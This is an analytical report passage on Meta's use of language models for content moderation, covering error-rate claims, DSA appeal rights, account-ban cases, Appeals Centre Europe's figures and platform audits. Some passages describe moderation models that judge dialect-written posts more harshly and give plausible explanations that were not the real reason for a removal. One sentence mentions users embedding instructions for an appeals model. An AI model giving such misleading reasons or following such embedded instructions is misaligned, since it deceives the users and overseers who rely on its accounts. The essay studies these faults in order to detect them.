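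| What falls by 13% | Wrongful removals by people | Wrongful removals by the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of wrongful removals | 995,000 | 866,000 | −13% |
| The share of removals that are wrong | 995,000 | 926,000 | −7% |
| Wrongful removals and misses combined | 995,000 | 1,251,000 | +26% |

In the last row, the model makes fewer mistakes overall because it misses so little, but it removes many more harmless posts. Meta's wording fits the first two rows better. Still, a company that wanted to reassure users about wrongful removals could publish the false positive rate.

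It also matters which people the model beat. Meta says that before deployment it compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", but the system only has to outperform current methods of enforcement, which could include hurried contractors and old classifiers. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues found language models about as good as a single non-expert reviewer and worse than the specialists. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with professional reviewers on content that advertisers might want to avoid. The reviewers were more accurate, though in one category one Gemini model found 95% of the violations and people found 96%.

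Models have improved a great deal since those tests, so an average gain of 13% over ordinary reviewers is quite believable, but it is modest. If reviewers were wrong in 10% of their decisions, the model would be wrong in 8.7%. If the model also made twice as many decisions as the reviewers had, it would make 74% more mistakes than they did.

Wrongful removals can fall overall while rising sharply for some users. In the example with the community, they could fall by 13% overall but double for the community if they fell by about 31% for everyone else. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, were therefore right to ask for results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

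### The early results on solicitation and scams

Meta reported in March 2026 that its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower.

If "rate" means the share of removals that were wrong, the number of wrongful removals fell by much less. Suppose people made 1,000 removals, 100 of them mistaken. A model that found twice as many violations with a 4% error rate would make 1,800 correct removals and 75 mistaken ones, 25% fewer than people made. This would still be a clear improvement on both kinds of error. It is the most persuasive result Meta has published, though it covers only one type of violation.

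Meta reported that one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught before. The figure doesn't measure how many attempts still succeed or how many legitimate messages the system blocks. For scale, Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, about 436,000 a day, although scam ads and login scams aren't directly comparable.

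Meta also reported an 80% fall in users' reports of accounts impersonating well-known people. These reports cover only the impersonators that users noticed, and they can't show whether the system also removed parody accounts or the accounts of people who share a celebrity's name.

### What Meta's employees described

Meta employees complained to the Guardian in November 2026 about lost nuance and errors outside English, which these averages could hide. They also said that the systems frequently remove content that should stay up. One employee said that automated systems work faster than people, so they can make mistakes at a greater scale.

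They also said that some "skeleton teams" had lost as much as two-thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian article quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026). One employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team, only to find that the whole team was gone. *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the same article described cuts to both low-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya, and full-time staff who handle complex cases.

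Meta cited its test results and called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless". It also pointed to its system for routing Arabic posts by dialect, which answers part of the complaint if enough moderators who know the dialects remain.

Such testimony is strongest on what the employees saw themselves. An employee who looked for a team and found it gone is a good witness to the cuts. A few well-described wrongful removals would also disprove a claim that the systems understand every language well. But the employees said "frequently" without giving a rate, so their accounts can't refute an average improvement of 13%.

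Platform-wide error counts also can't establish that language models caused the errors. The Guardian described Meta's moderation as a combination of language models and older algorithms that even employees find opaque. An employee may know that a post was removed but not which part of the system removed it.

The same problem affects the article's count of account takedowns. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many a month. Some of the rise may be because more people knew about the group and contacted it. Meta said that most of the takedowns in Brazil, one of the countries the group monitored, complied with court orders or electoral rules. If so, those takedowns were not the model's mistakes.

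The staff cuts could still affect Meta's own figures. Measuring precision and prevalence requires people who can label difficult posts correctly, including posts in smaller languages. Meta promised in March to strengthen its specialised policy teams. If it has instead lost the people who would recognise a mistake in Swahili, its measured precision could rise because nobody notices those mistakes any more.

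### Whether accuracy is the right goal

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy. A model can be accurate only if there is a correct answer, and in hard cases people reasonably disagree about what it is. Even judges with months to consider a case disagree. Huang counted 43 free speech cases decided by the US Supreme Court over 20 years, and 26 of them had at least one dissent.

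A case can be hard because the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. In one case of conflicting rules, Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance. A model's score on such a post would mostly reflect which value the labeller preferred. Huang also worries that pursuing perfect accuracy would impose one set of values on users from very different cultures.

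Huang argues that platforms should instead aim for legitimacy, meaning that people have good reason to accept a platform's use of its power. In hard cases, the platform must give a well-reasoned explanation and let users take part in the process. In easy cases, which Huang considers the great majority, it should be accurate, fast and open about how it decides.

But most wrongful removals may have nothing to do with deep disagreements about values. If a tenth of the 995,000 wrongful removals in the example were hard cases, nearly 900,000 people would still have lost posts that plainly broke no rule. If a community suffers such errors at three times the usual rate, no explanation can resolve its complaint.

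Huang largely accepts this. Huang's framework keeps accuracy as a goal for easy cases and requires errors to be distributed fairly between groups. Huang writes that even a system that was right 99.99% of the time would be worrying if LGBTQ people or racial minorities suffered most of the errors. The argument is therefore a good reason to stop relying on one overall score, but it doesn't justify abandoning error rates altogether.

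Deciding which cases are easy is the harder problem. Huang suggests that language models could do this sorting, but that is risky given the warning about model confidence in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*. Disagreement between moderators is an imperfect guide too. In one of the disputed cases that Alipour and colleagues studied, a keyword filter for racism removed a comment that greeted a "fellow europoor" and joked about body fat, and moderators put it back. The case was disputed only because a bot had reacted to a word, and it was easy for any person who read the comment.

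Whether a post counts as a hard case can also depend on who labels it. A greeting in African American English may look ambiguous to a labeller who doesn't know the dialect but clear to one who does. If a platform lets the first labeller classify such posts as hard cases, it will leave some of the errors that fall most unequally across groups out of its figures, treating them as reasonable disagreements. It would be fairer to have several people who know the dialect or language label the posts, treat the ones they agree on as easy, and compare false positive and miss rates between groups on those posts.

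## How appeals work and what they miss

Error rates describe a platform as a whole, but a user who has lost a post or an account wants one decision corrected. The usual way to do this is to appeal to the platform, which then looks at the case again. In some places, the user can then take the case to someone outside the company. Three articles of the DSA give users in the EU unusually detailed rights.

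### From the notice to the courts

Suppose a platform removes the post in which a woman quotes rape threats from her inbox. Article 17 requires the platform to tell her what it did and give clear, specific reasons. The notice must state the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule the post supposedly broke, any use of automation in finding or judging the post, and how she can challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, cuts off its earnings or suspends an account.

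Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a removal, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong, and give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone to make them. This rule doesn't cover the original removal, which a model can make with no person involved.

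The wording leaves open how much the staff must do. Reading the post, the thread and her explanation clearly satisfies it, but a reviewer who approves a model's recommendation every five seconds might also technically comply while adding almost nothing.

Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to an independent body certified by an EU country's regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and users pay little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind it. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

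| Where the appeal goes | Who decides | Does the decision bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform, under staff supervision | Yes, as its own decision |
| Dispute body (Article 21) | A certified outside organisation | No |
| Oversight Board | The Board, for cases about Meta that it agrees to take | Yes, for that case |
| Court | A judge | Yes |

She can also go to court, but the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaching the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A claim under her contract with the platform may be more promising, but few people would go to court over one post.

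The Oversight Board accepts appeals from Meta's users worldwide but decides very few of them. In June 2026 it published its first decision on a permanent account ban, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had referred the case itself, and the Board upheld the ban. The Board also called on platforms to explain account bans in detail, disclose the role of automation in reviews, let users give written reasons for an appeal, and prioritise human review in "edge cases". The last of these is weaker than Article 20, which covers every complaint. It also depends on the platform recognising edge cases, and it may miss those that its model classifies with high confidence.

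Outside the EU, users mostly depend on whatever appeals the company offers, though some countries have their own systems. In India, government-appointed committees hear appeals against platforms' decisions, which offers little reassurance to users whose posts criticised the government. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after killing her accounts* (2026) covers the case of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman. She told The Canadian Press that Meta deleted her 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September 2026, and that she could reach only AI chatbots, which didn't resolve the problem. Meta had not replied to the agency when it published, so only her side is public.

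### The account bans of 2026

In July 2026 the New York Times reported on several people who had lost accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her it had flagged her accounts for deletion because she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision," according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

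That sentence seems to conflict with the DSA. Portugal is in the EU, so Hanson could have taken the case to a dispute body, and Article 20 required Meta to tell her so. Meta may have mentioned this elsewhere in its reply, but few people would look for another option after reading that there was none.

Meta restored her account and apologised after the Times raised the case. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese article on the Times report, gives Meta's findings on all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. Meta found that it had wrongly banned two, including the Hansons', and rightly banned one. The other two had been hacked, and Meta said it was right to ban them because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. It then returned both accounts to their owners.

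One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group run by Athenia Rodney that commemorates the end of slavery in the US. Meta's notice said only that its technology had found a breach of the rules and acted on it. Rodney searched the group's photo archive for whatever had triggered the ban and found nothing. If Meta had named the post and the time it appeared, she could have seen at once that someone else had published it. But she lives in Atlanta, so Article 17 did not entitle her to those details.

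More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*, which appears to be the same petition, also asks for figures by country on bans that AI triggered. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its account-ban case. Many commenters said they had received no explanation, could not appeal, or had an appeal that seemed automatic, though users can't see who or what reviewed their appeal. People with a grievance are the most likely to sign or comment, so neither number measures how common wrongful bans are.

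Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts and repeated its claim that the newer ones make fewer mistakes than people do. The first claim is plausible because Meta announced the wider rollout of its newer tools only in March. Bloomberg Government reported that those newer tools were built on language models. If Meta is right about the older tools, these cases are not evidence that a language model wrongly banned anyone.

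But the reply explains only the bans, not why Hanson lost her appeal. Meta had promised that people would make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement", a contrast Notebookcheck also pointed out. Constantin describes the refusal as automated and writes that Meta had announced in March that AI would handle appeals. Meta had promised the opposite for account bans in that announcement, though one of its two posts that day said only that people would "play a key role".

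Meta may have denied Hanson's appeal without any person looking at it, which would have broken Article 20 and, if the denial came after March 19, Meta's own promise. A person may instead have reviewed the case and got it wrong, or "final decision" may refer to a later stage of review that Hanson never reached. Meta could settle this by telling users whether a person decided their appeal. Article 20 does not expressly require that, since Article 17's duty to disclose automation applies to the original decision.

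### When a report fails

When a platform leaves a harmful post up, the post's author has no reason to appeal. Only someone who reported the post can appeal the decision and get the miss corrected.

The Oversight Board's case shows how badly this can work. The banned account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta didn't review either threat quickly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the complaint to internal teams. Meta first removed only a post that used a sexual insult against her, and recognised the two threats after the employees raised the matter again. Someone without contacts at Meta would have had to rely on the ordinary reporting system.

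Article 20 extends the right to complain to anyone who has submitted a "notice", the DSA's term for a report of illegal content. Article 21 also lets them go to a dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, takes cases about reported posts that stayed up, but it decides whether the posts break the platform's own rules, not whether they are illegal.

Many reports never reach a decision. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's reporting process was so long that many users gave up. It also criticised Meta for not letting people attach evidence to an appeal, such as proof that a Facebook page was theirs.

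On November 30, 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to carry them out. Users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories, such as fraud, rather than write a legal justification. Meta will fill in the post's web address and, for logged-in users, their name. It will also separate reports of illegal content from reports of broken platform rules, and drop messages that suggest consulting a lawyer first, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

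People who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. This could help both kinds of appeal. A woman whose post quoted threats could attach the original messages, and a man reporting the post that says he "should sleep lightly this week" could explain that its author has followed him home.

The agreement covers only how users submit complaints. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the Commission has not found that Meta complies with all the DSA's rules on reporting. Martha Dimitratou, the founder of Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will review the new evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for reversing wrongful bans. Both requests are sensible, because a text box is of little use if the next decision is as poor as the first. By settling, Meta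 avoided a possible DSA fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A few days later, the Commission separately accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). The findings are preliminary and don't change the reporting tools.

### What Appeals Centre Europe found

Appeals Centre Europe publishes the most detailed figures on appeals made outside the platforms. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Google Maps. Staff check whether a dispute falls within the centre's remit, then ask the platform for the content. They compare the decision with the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account, and uphold or overturn it.

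Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It overturned 74% of the decisions for which it could review the content. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre initially accepted more than 19,600 disputes as eligible and decided nearly 5,000 after seeing the content. The 74% therefore applies to less than an eighth of the disputes the centre received.

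The centre also reviewed more than 1,000 posts that users had reported as scams but platforms had left up, and found that 86% broke the platform's rules (Irish Legal News, *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud and scam content*, 2026). One post used a faked video of a Moldovan economist to promise a 2,000% return on investments. This is a serious finding about how platforms handle user reports, because scams are supposed to be among the areas where automation does best.

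The centre's previous report gave an overall overturn rate of 59%. An increase in scam cases can explain only part of the rise. If scams made up 1,000 of the 5,000 reviewed cases, the centre would still have overturned about 71% of the others. Platforms may have made more mistakes, or people may have sent in stronger cases. The two reports also share six months of data, so their figures don't cleanly compare one year with the next.

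The previous report, *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (Appeals Centre Europe, 2026), gives a fuller breakdown:

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Most of the cases in the last row came from hate speech reports, and civil society groups filed many of them in bulk. One Slovak group, digiQ, which knows the platforms' rules and chooses which posts to contest, won 84% of its reviewed cases. The overturn rate for posts left up ranged from 80% for scams to zero in 19 cases about restricted goods, so a change in what people complain about can change the average even if platforms behave as before.

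RTÉ (2025) reported that platforms will pay for the centre through a fee for each case. This gives the centre an interest in attracting disputes, but it upheld nearly half of the removals and most of the suspensions it reviewed, so it doesn't seem to side with users automatically.

A decision in the user's favour may also change nothing. The centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three civil society groups, but it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, it reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram and found that all of them broke Meta's rules, but several were still up when it published the report. It has had some successes. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude, and Meta restored the photo in March.

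### Decisions made without seeing the content

The centre can't review a removed post unless the platform sends it. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. If a reported post is still up, the centre may open the link and review the post.

Most of the centre's decisions in the year to March 2026 were defaults. It issued 7,378 of them, along with 1,714 decisions that overturned the platform after a review and 1,193 that upheld it. The published overturn rate of 59% is 1,714 out of the 2,907 reviewed cases. If the centre had counted defaults as wins for the user, the rate would have been 88%.

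In the centre's first report, published in 2025, "more than three-quarters" of decisions went against the platforms, but that figure included defaults, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The 74% from November 2026 excludes them, so the similarity between the two figures wrongly suggests that nothing had changed.

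A default decision shows only that the platform failed to supply what the centre needed, not that it made a mistake. The platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% to 88% of all the cases decided that year, depending on the posts nobody reviewed. The platforms also chose which content to send to the centre, so the cases it reviewed may not be typical of the rest.

Banned users lose the most when platforms withhold content from the centre. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, though the centre says Meta has since improved somewhat. Google sent two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the year to September 2026. A platform that withholds the evidence loses the case, but it can ignore the decision and keep the account closed.

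### Overturn rates and error rates

People are more likely to appeal if they believe they are right, and only the most persistent take a case to an outside body, so an overturn rate of 74% doesn't mean that platforms are wrong three-quarters of the time.

The invented platform removes 5,495,000 posts, 995,000 of them by mistake, so 18% of its removals are wrong. If 5% of the people who wrongly lost a post appeal, compared with 0.5% of those who broke the rules, the platform receives 49,750 appeals against wrongful removals and 22,500 against correct ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 69% of these appeals, almost four times the 18% of removals that were wrong.

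The overturn rate can also make moderation look more accurate than it is. If the reviewer on the same platform recognised only one mistake in ten, the overturn rate would be about 7%. The company could present this as evidence that its moderation is accurate, even though it had made the same number of wrongful removals. A low overturn rate is reassuring only if someone independent has checked the failed appeals.

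Appeals are better suited to finding particular faults than to estimating the overall error rate, which requires a random sample of the company's decisions. If a dispute body keeps overturning removals of breast cancer photos, the platform has a problem with the rule behind them, even if such removals are rare.

### How few mistakes appeals correct

Appeals can correct only the mistakes that people contest. If a platform makes W wrongful removals, users appeal a share *a* of them, and the platform reverses a share *c* of those, the number still standing is

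W × (1 − a × c)

If users appeal 5% of a million wrongful removals and reviewers reverse half of the removals appealed, 25,000 are reversed and 975,000 stand. Perfect reviewers would reverse all 50,000 appealed removals, which would still leave 950,000. Doubling the appeal rate to 10% would have the same effect, so the new text box and simpler forms could matter as much as better decisions.

An outside body reverses few additional wrongful removals. If 1% of the 25,000 people who lost their appeals took their cases to one, won them all and had every decision carried out, 250 more removals would be reversed and 974,750 wrongful removals would remain.

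Some people are also more likely to appeal than others. A business that depends on its account will probably persist, while a teenager whose joke was removed may not bother. Someone who reads the notice in a second language, or fears drawing attention to a political post, has more reason to give up. If a community suffers wrongful removals at three times the usual rate and appeals half as often, then even if its appeals succeed as often as other users' do, its rate of uncorrected removals will be more than three times the usual rate.

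Unappealed mistakes can also add up. Meta may give an account a "strike" when it removes a post. Strikes expire after a year, but an account with enough of them loses features and eventually gets banned. Someone who doesn't appeal three wrongful removals because each seemed trivial may be much closer to losing the account after a fourth.

Appeals correct an even smaller share of misses. Suppose a platform misses 500,000 violations, users report 10% of them, and the platform acts on half of those reports. It then wrongly keeps up 25,000 reported posts. If 2% of the people who reported those posts appeal and half succeed, appeals correct 250 of the 500,000 misses. Reporting corrects 25,000, so reducing the number of clicks needed to report a post is worthwhile even if few people appeal.

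A platform can use a successful appeal to find other posts removed by the same mistake. If it restores a funeral notice that contains the word "shaheed", it can search its recent removals for similar notices and recheck them all, including those whose authors never appealed. The DSA doesn't require this for individual complaints, but rechecking similar posts is probably the only way appeals could correct a large share of wrongful removals.

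### When the second reviewer makes the same mistake

*c* depends on how often the second reviewer is right about posts that the first one got wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. A model that is right about 99.85% of all posts could still be wrong about every post that reaches it on appeal, because those are the posts that led to errors in the first review.

Suppose users appeal 50,000 wrongful removals. A reviewer who misjudges 10% of harmless posts, independently of the first model's errors, would restore 45,000. A related model that repeats 70% of the first model's mistakes would restore 15,000. The same model with the same prompt and no new information would restore only the few posts whose verdicts changed by chance.

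Two models are likely to share mistakes if they were trained on the same text or labels, or if one was trained on the other's verdicts. Buying models from different companies only partly prevents this. In Törnberg's test, 18 of 19 models, from several developers, labeled messages toxic more often when the messages were in African American English. If one of those 18 reviewed another's decision, it could easily repeat the mistake.

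Other errors are closer to accidents, such as those that depend on the random seed used in training or the wording of the prompt. A second model or a differently worded prompt has a good chance of correcting them. Automated appeals would therefore work best for errors that could affect anyone, and worst for those that repeatedly affect the same dialect or community. If a company reported only its overall reversal rate, readers could not see this difference.

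Human reviewers can make the same mistakes as the model. A reviewer who doesn't know a post's dialect may misread a greeting as the model did, particularly since some models learned from such reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who sees the model's decision first may also defer to it. It would be safer to have reviewers judge the post before seeing the model's decision, and to send posts in a dialect to someone who speaks it.

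New information helps whoever decides an appeal. If the first model saw only a single post, the second reviewer should get the thread, the user's explanation and any files. A language model can read all of this quickly and may well make a good first judge of appeals if a person reviews the ones it would reject. But users can lie in their explanation or use it to give the model instructions, so the prompt should present the explanation as a claim to check.

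Letting models decide appeals also creates a longer-term risk. Meta's models were trained partly on reviewers' decisions on earlier appeals. If a model starts deciding appeals and its successor is trained on those decisions, a wrongly rejected appeal becomes a training example of a correct removal.

### Reasons that did not drive the verdict

To contest a decision, a user has to know the reason for it. A language model can write an explanation that looks like the statement of reasons required by Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but that explanation may not be what led to the decision. ShieldGemma, for example, gives its verdict before its explanation. If a model flagged a message because of the user's dialect, it would probably cite the message's "aggressive tone", since no platform has a rule against dialects.

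An appeal can fail because the reason the user was given for a removal wasn't the real one. Suppose a model removes a post because of its dialect but cites its tone. The user explains that her tone was friendly, but a second model reacts to the same dialect and rejects the appeal with another plausible reason.

A model's explanation for removing a post can be useful as a justification even if it describes the model's workings inaccurately. A reviewer can check whether the post contains the words the explanation quotes and whether the rule prohibits them, and should restore the post if either answer is no. That may be enough for an individual appeal. Higher courts find judges' written reasons useful, though those don't record everything that influenced the judges either.

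To prevent similar mistakes, a platform needs to know what actually caused the model to remove a post. It can test the stated reason by changing the post and running the model again. If the stated reason is the phrase "I will murder you" in a joke about the end of a novel, the platform can delete the phrase and see whether the model still removes the post. If it does, the phrase was not the whole reason. The platform can also rewrite the same message in standard English to check whether dialect affected the decision. These tests take a few extra runs of the model, so a platform could perform them automatically on every appeal before a person reads it.

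## Who outside the company can check

A platform that tested the stated reason in every appeal would learn a lot about its own mistakes, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders depend on what companies publish, what the law lets them demand and what they can learn from their own tests.

Outsiders are best able to check platforms in the EU. The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all qualify. The Commission added Reddit in August 2026, as Peers notes, so Reddit's use of language models to enforce community rules will also be audited yearly.

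| Who checks | Who pays | What they can see | What they can compel | Failures they could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under Article 37 | The platform | Internal records, systems and staff | Cooperation, but no changes | Wrongful removals, misses and refusals |
| European Commission and national regulators | Public funds, including a yearly fee from large platforms | Whatever they demand | Data, explanations, changes and fines | Wrongful removals, misses and refusals |
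| Researchers with data access under Article 40 | Universities and grants | Public data, and internal data if a regulator approves | Nothing by themselves | Misses, and the other two with internal data |
| Researchers testing from outside | Universities, grants and charities | Responses to their own test posts | Nothing | Wrongful removals and misses, and refusals if they can query the model |
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Case files and, in confidence, Meta's new system | Decisions on single cases | Wrongful removals and misses, and refusals if Meta shares its logs |

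None of them has yet published error rates for Meta's new system.

### The records that companies publish

Article 15 requires platforms to report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation. They must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their tools, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The article doesn't define that rate, so the invented platform with a billion posts could report any of four figures for the same system: 18% (the share of its removals that were wrong), 10% (the share of violations it missed), 0.15% (the share of all its decisions that were wrong) or 0.1% (the share of harmless posts it removed).

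TikTok's published accuracy figures are hard to compare. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items in the EU. For the second half, it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of mistakes tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. On 27.8 million removals, mistakes would rise from about 220,000 to 670,000. But TikTok may have changed its measure, since new EU reporting templates came into use between the two reports. "Confirmed" could also mean that reviewers checked a random sample, or only that few users won an appeal. Neither percentage covers misses.

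The templates should make later reports easier to compare. Companies used to choose their own formats and categories, and they published the first harmonised reports in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. Some gaps come from the companies' record-keeping. Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) for Facebook says that some of its data could not be limited to Facebook.

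Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break their accuracy figures down by the official languages of EU countries. Those figures would show if a model works well in German but badly in Maltese. Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili are not official languages of any EU country, so the rule doesn't cover them, even for people who live in Paris or Berlin. It doesn't cover dialects either, so if a model often misread African American English, the figure for English as a whole might barely change.

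KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reviews the 2025 audits of 23 platforms and search engines. Auditors found that some transparency reports gave no accuracy or error rates for automated tools, and that others did not break them down by language. Three services received negative opinions on the paragraph of Article 42 that requires the language breakdown, and seven received positive opinions with comments. That paragraph also covers moderation staff, so some of those remarks may be about staffing. Auditors also found published figures that didn't match the companies' internal data.

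The EU's public database of reasons is far more detailed. When a platform restricts a post, it must send the Commission the statement of reasons it gave the user, without personal data. The database is updated almost in real time, so researchers could notice if a platform's hate speech removals doubled in a week. That increase might be the first public sign of a new model or prompt.

But the database doesn't contain the posts, so nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was right. It also doesn't record misses, because a platform gives no reasons for leaving a post alone. If the model refuses to judge a post and software removes it for that reason, the entry may look like any other automated removal for hate speech.

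The entries also have errors. KPMG reports that auditors found duplicates and missing statements. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a meeting on December 2, 2026, where officials and platforms discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the transparency reports.

### Auditors paid by the platforms

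Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can inspect internal records, question staff and test systems, so it could count refusals, which almost nobody else outside the company can do.

The platform also chooses the auditor. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out most of the early audits. X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit and replaced it for the second. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets the change as an attempt to reset the process. Under the EU's audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, platforms must write the conditions on independence and conflicts of interest into their contracts with auditors. That helps, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova,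 Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk of "audit capture" and describes several alternatives as overlooked, including rotating audit firms and state-funded auditors.

Auditors have been critical so far, giving 19 of the 23 services in KPMG's review a negative overall opinion. KPMG audits platforms, so it has an interest in presenting audits as useful, but the opinions it reviewed are public.

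The overall audit opinions are less informative than they look. X received no negative opinion on any single obligation, yet its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were about to make the best-documented move to language models, but their auditors cited the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

The auditors' methods are a bigger problem than their fees. Solarova and colleagues studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed an assurance standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspected documents, watched procedures, interviewed managers, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods suit an accounting system, because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless someone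 changes it. But a platform can change a policy prompt in minutes, and if it did so every week, an audit that tested one version would miss the other 51 that year.

The audits also rely on information from the company, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on a video. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who accepted those explanations would have approved a false account of how the system worked. The audits that Solarova and colleagues examined covered recommendations, advertising and protections for minors, but language models can also write false explanations for removals.

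Article 14 requires platforms to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. KPMG's review reports that all the audited services did so, and that auditors relied mostly on processes and controls that other articles cover. Such a check can establish that a platform has an appeals process and a training programme for reviewers, but it cannot detect a model that flags a harmless message more often when it is written in African American English.

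Many of the auditors' criticisms of moderation concern notices and delays. Under the DSA, platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge it. The share of negative audit opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43% in a year. The share rose from 15% to 24% for the duty to tell users the outcome of an appeal, and fell from 26% to 5% for the duty to give users a statement of reasons. Late notices harm users, including those who lose their accounts. But a platform could remove a harmless post and still pass an audit of these duties if its notice was prompt and complete.

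### What the 2026 reports cover

The audits in KPMG's review cover a period before Meta's announcement of March 2026, so the next set of reports matters more for language models. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the main themes of these reports on December 1, before companies had published them all.

Child safety dominates the reported audit findings. In the clearest one, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had argued that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, so a paid auditor can evidently contradict its client on a question of substance.

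Scott and Jahangir also chart how 12 services address four topics (the EU's guidelines on minors, age checks, the risks of generative AI, and scams), but not the accuracy of automated moderation. Their examples of AI risks involve what people make or do with AI, such as fake reviews, sexual images and conversations with chatbots about suicide, rather than models that judge posts. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-made video on TikTok. Without that total, nobody can calculate how many it missed.

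Companies write the risk assessments themselves, and outsiders have found them hard to use. ECNL reviewed the assessments that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X published between 2023 and 2025. Many ran to more than 100 pages but lacked the detail needed to understand the platforms' decisions and their effects on people's rights, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*. KGI's *Measuring Risk I* compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents that emerged in US lawsuits and found significant gaps between the companies' public claims and their handling of risks. Although the comparison focused on minors, it is a good reason to check a company's claims about moderation against its internal records, which US courts can force it to hand over.

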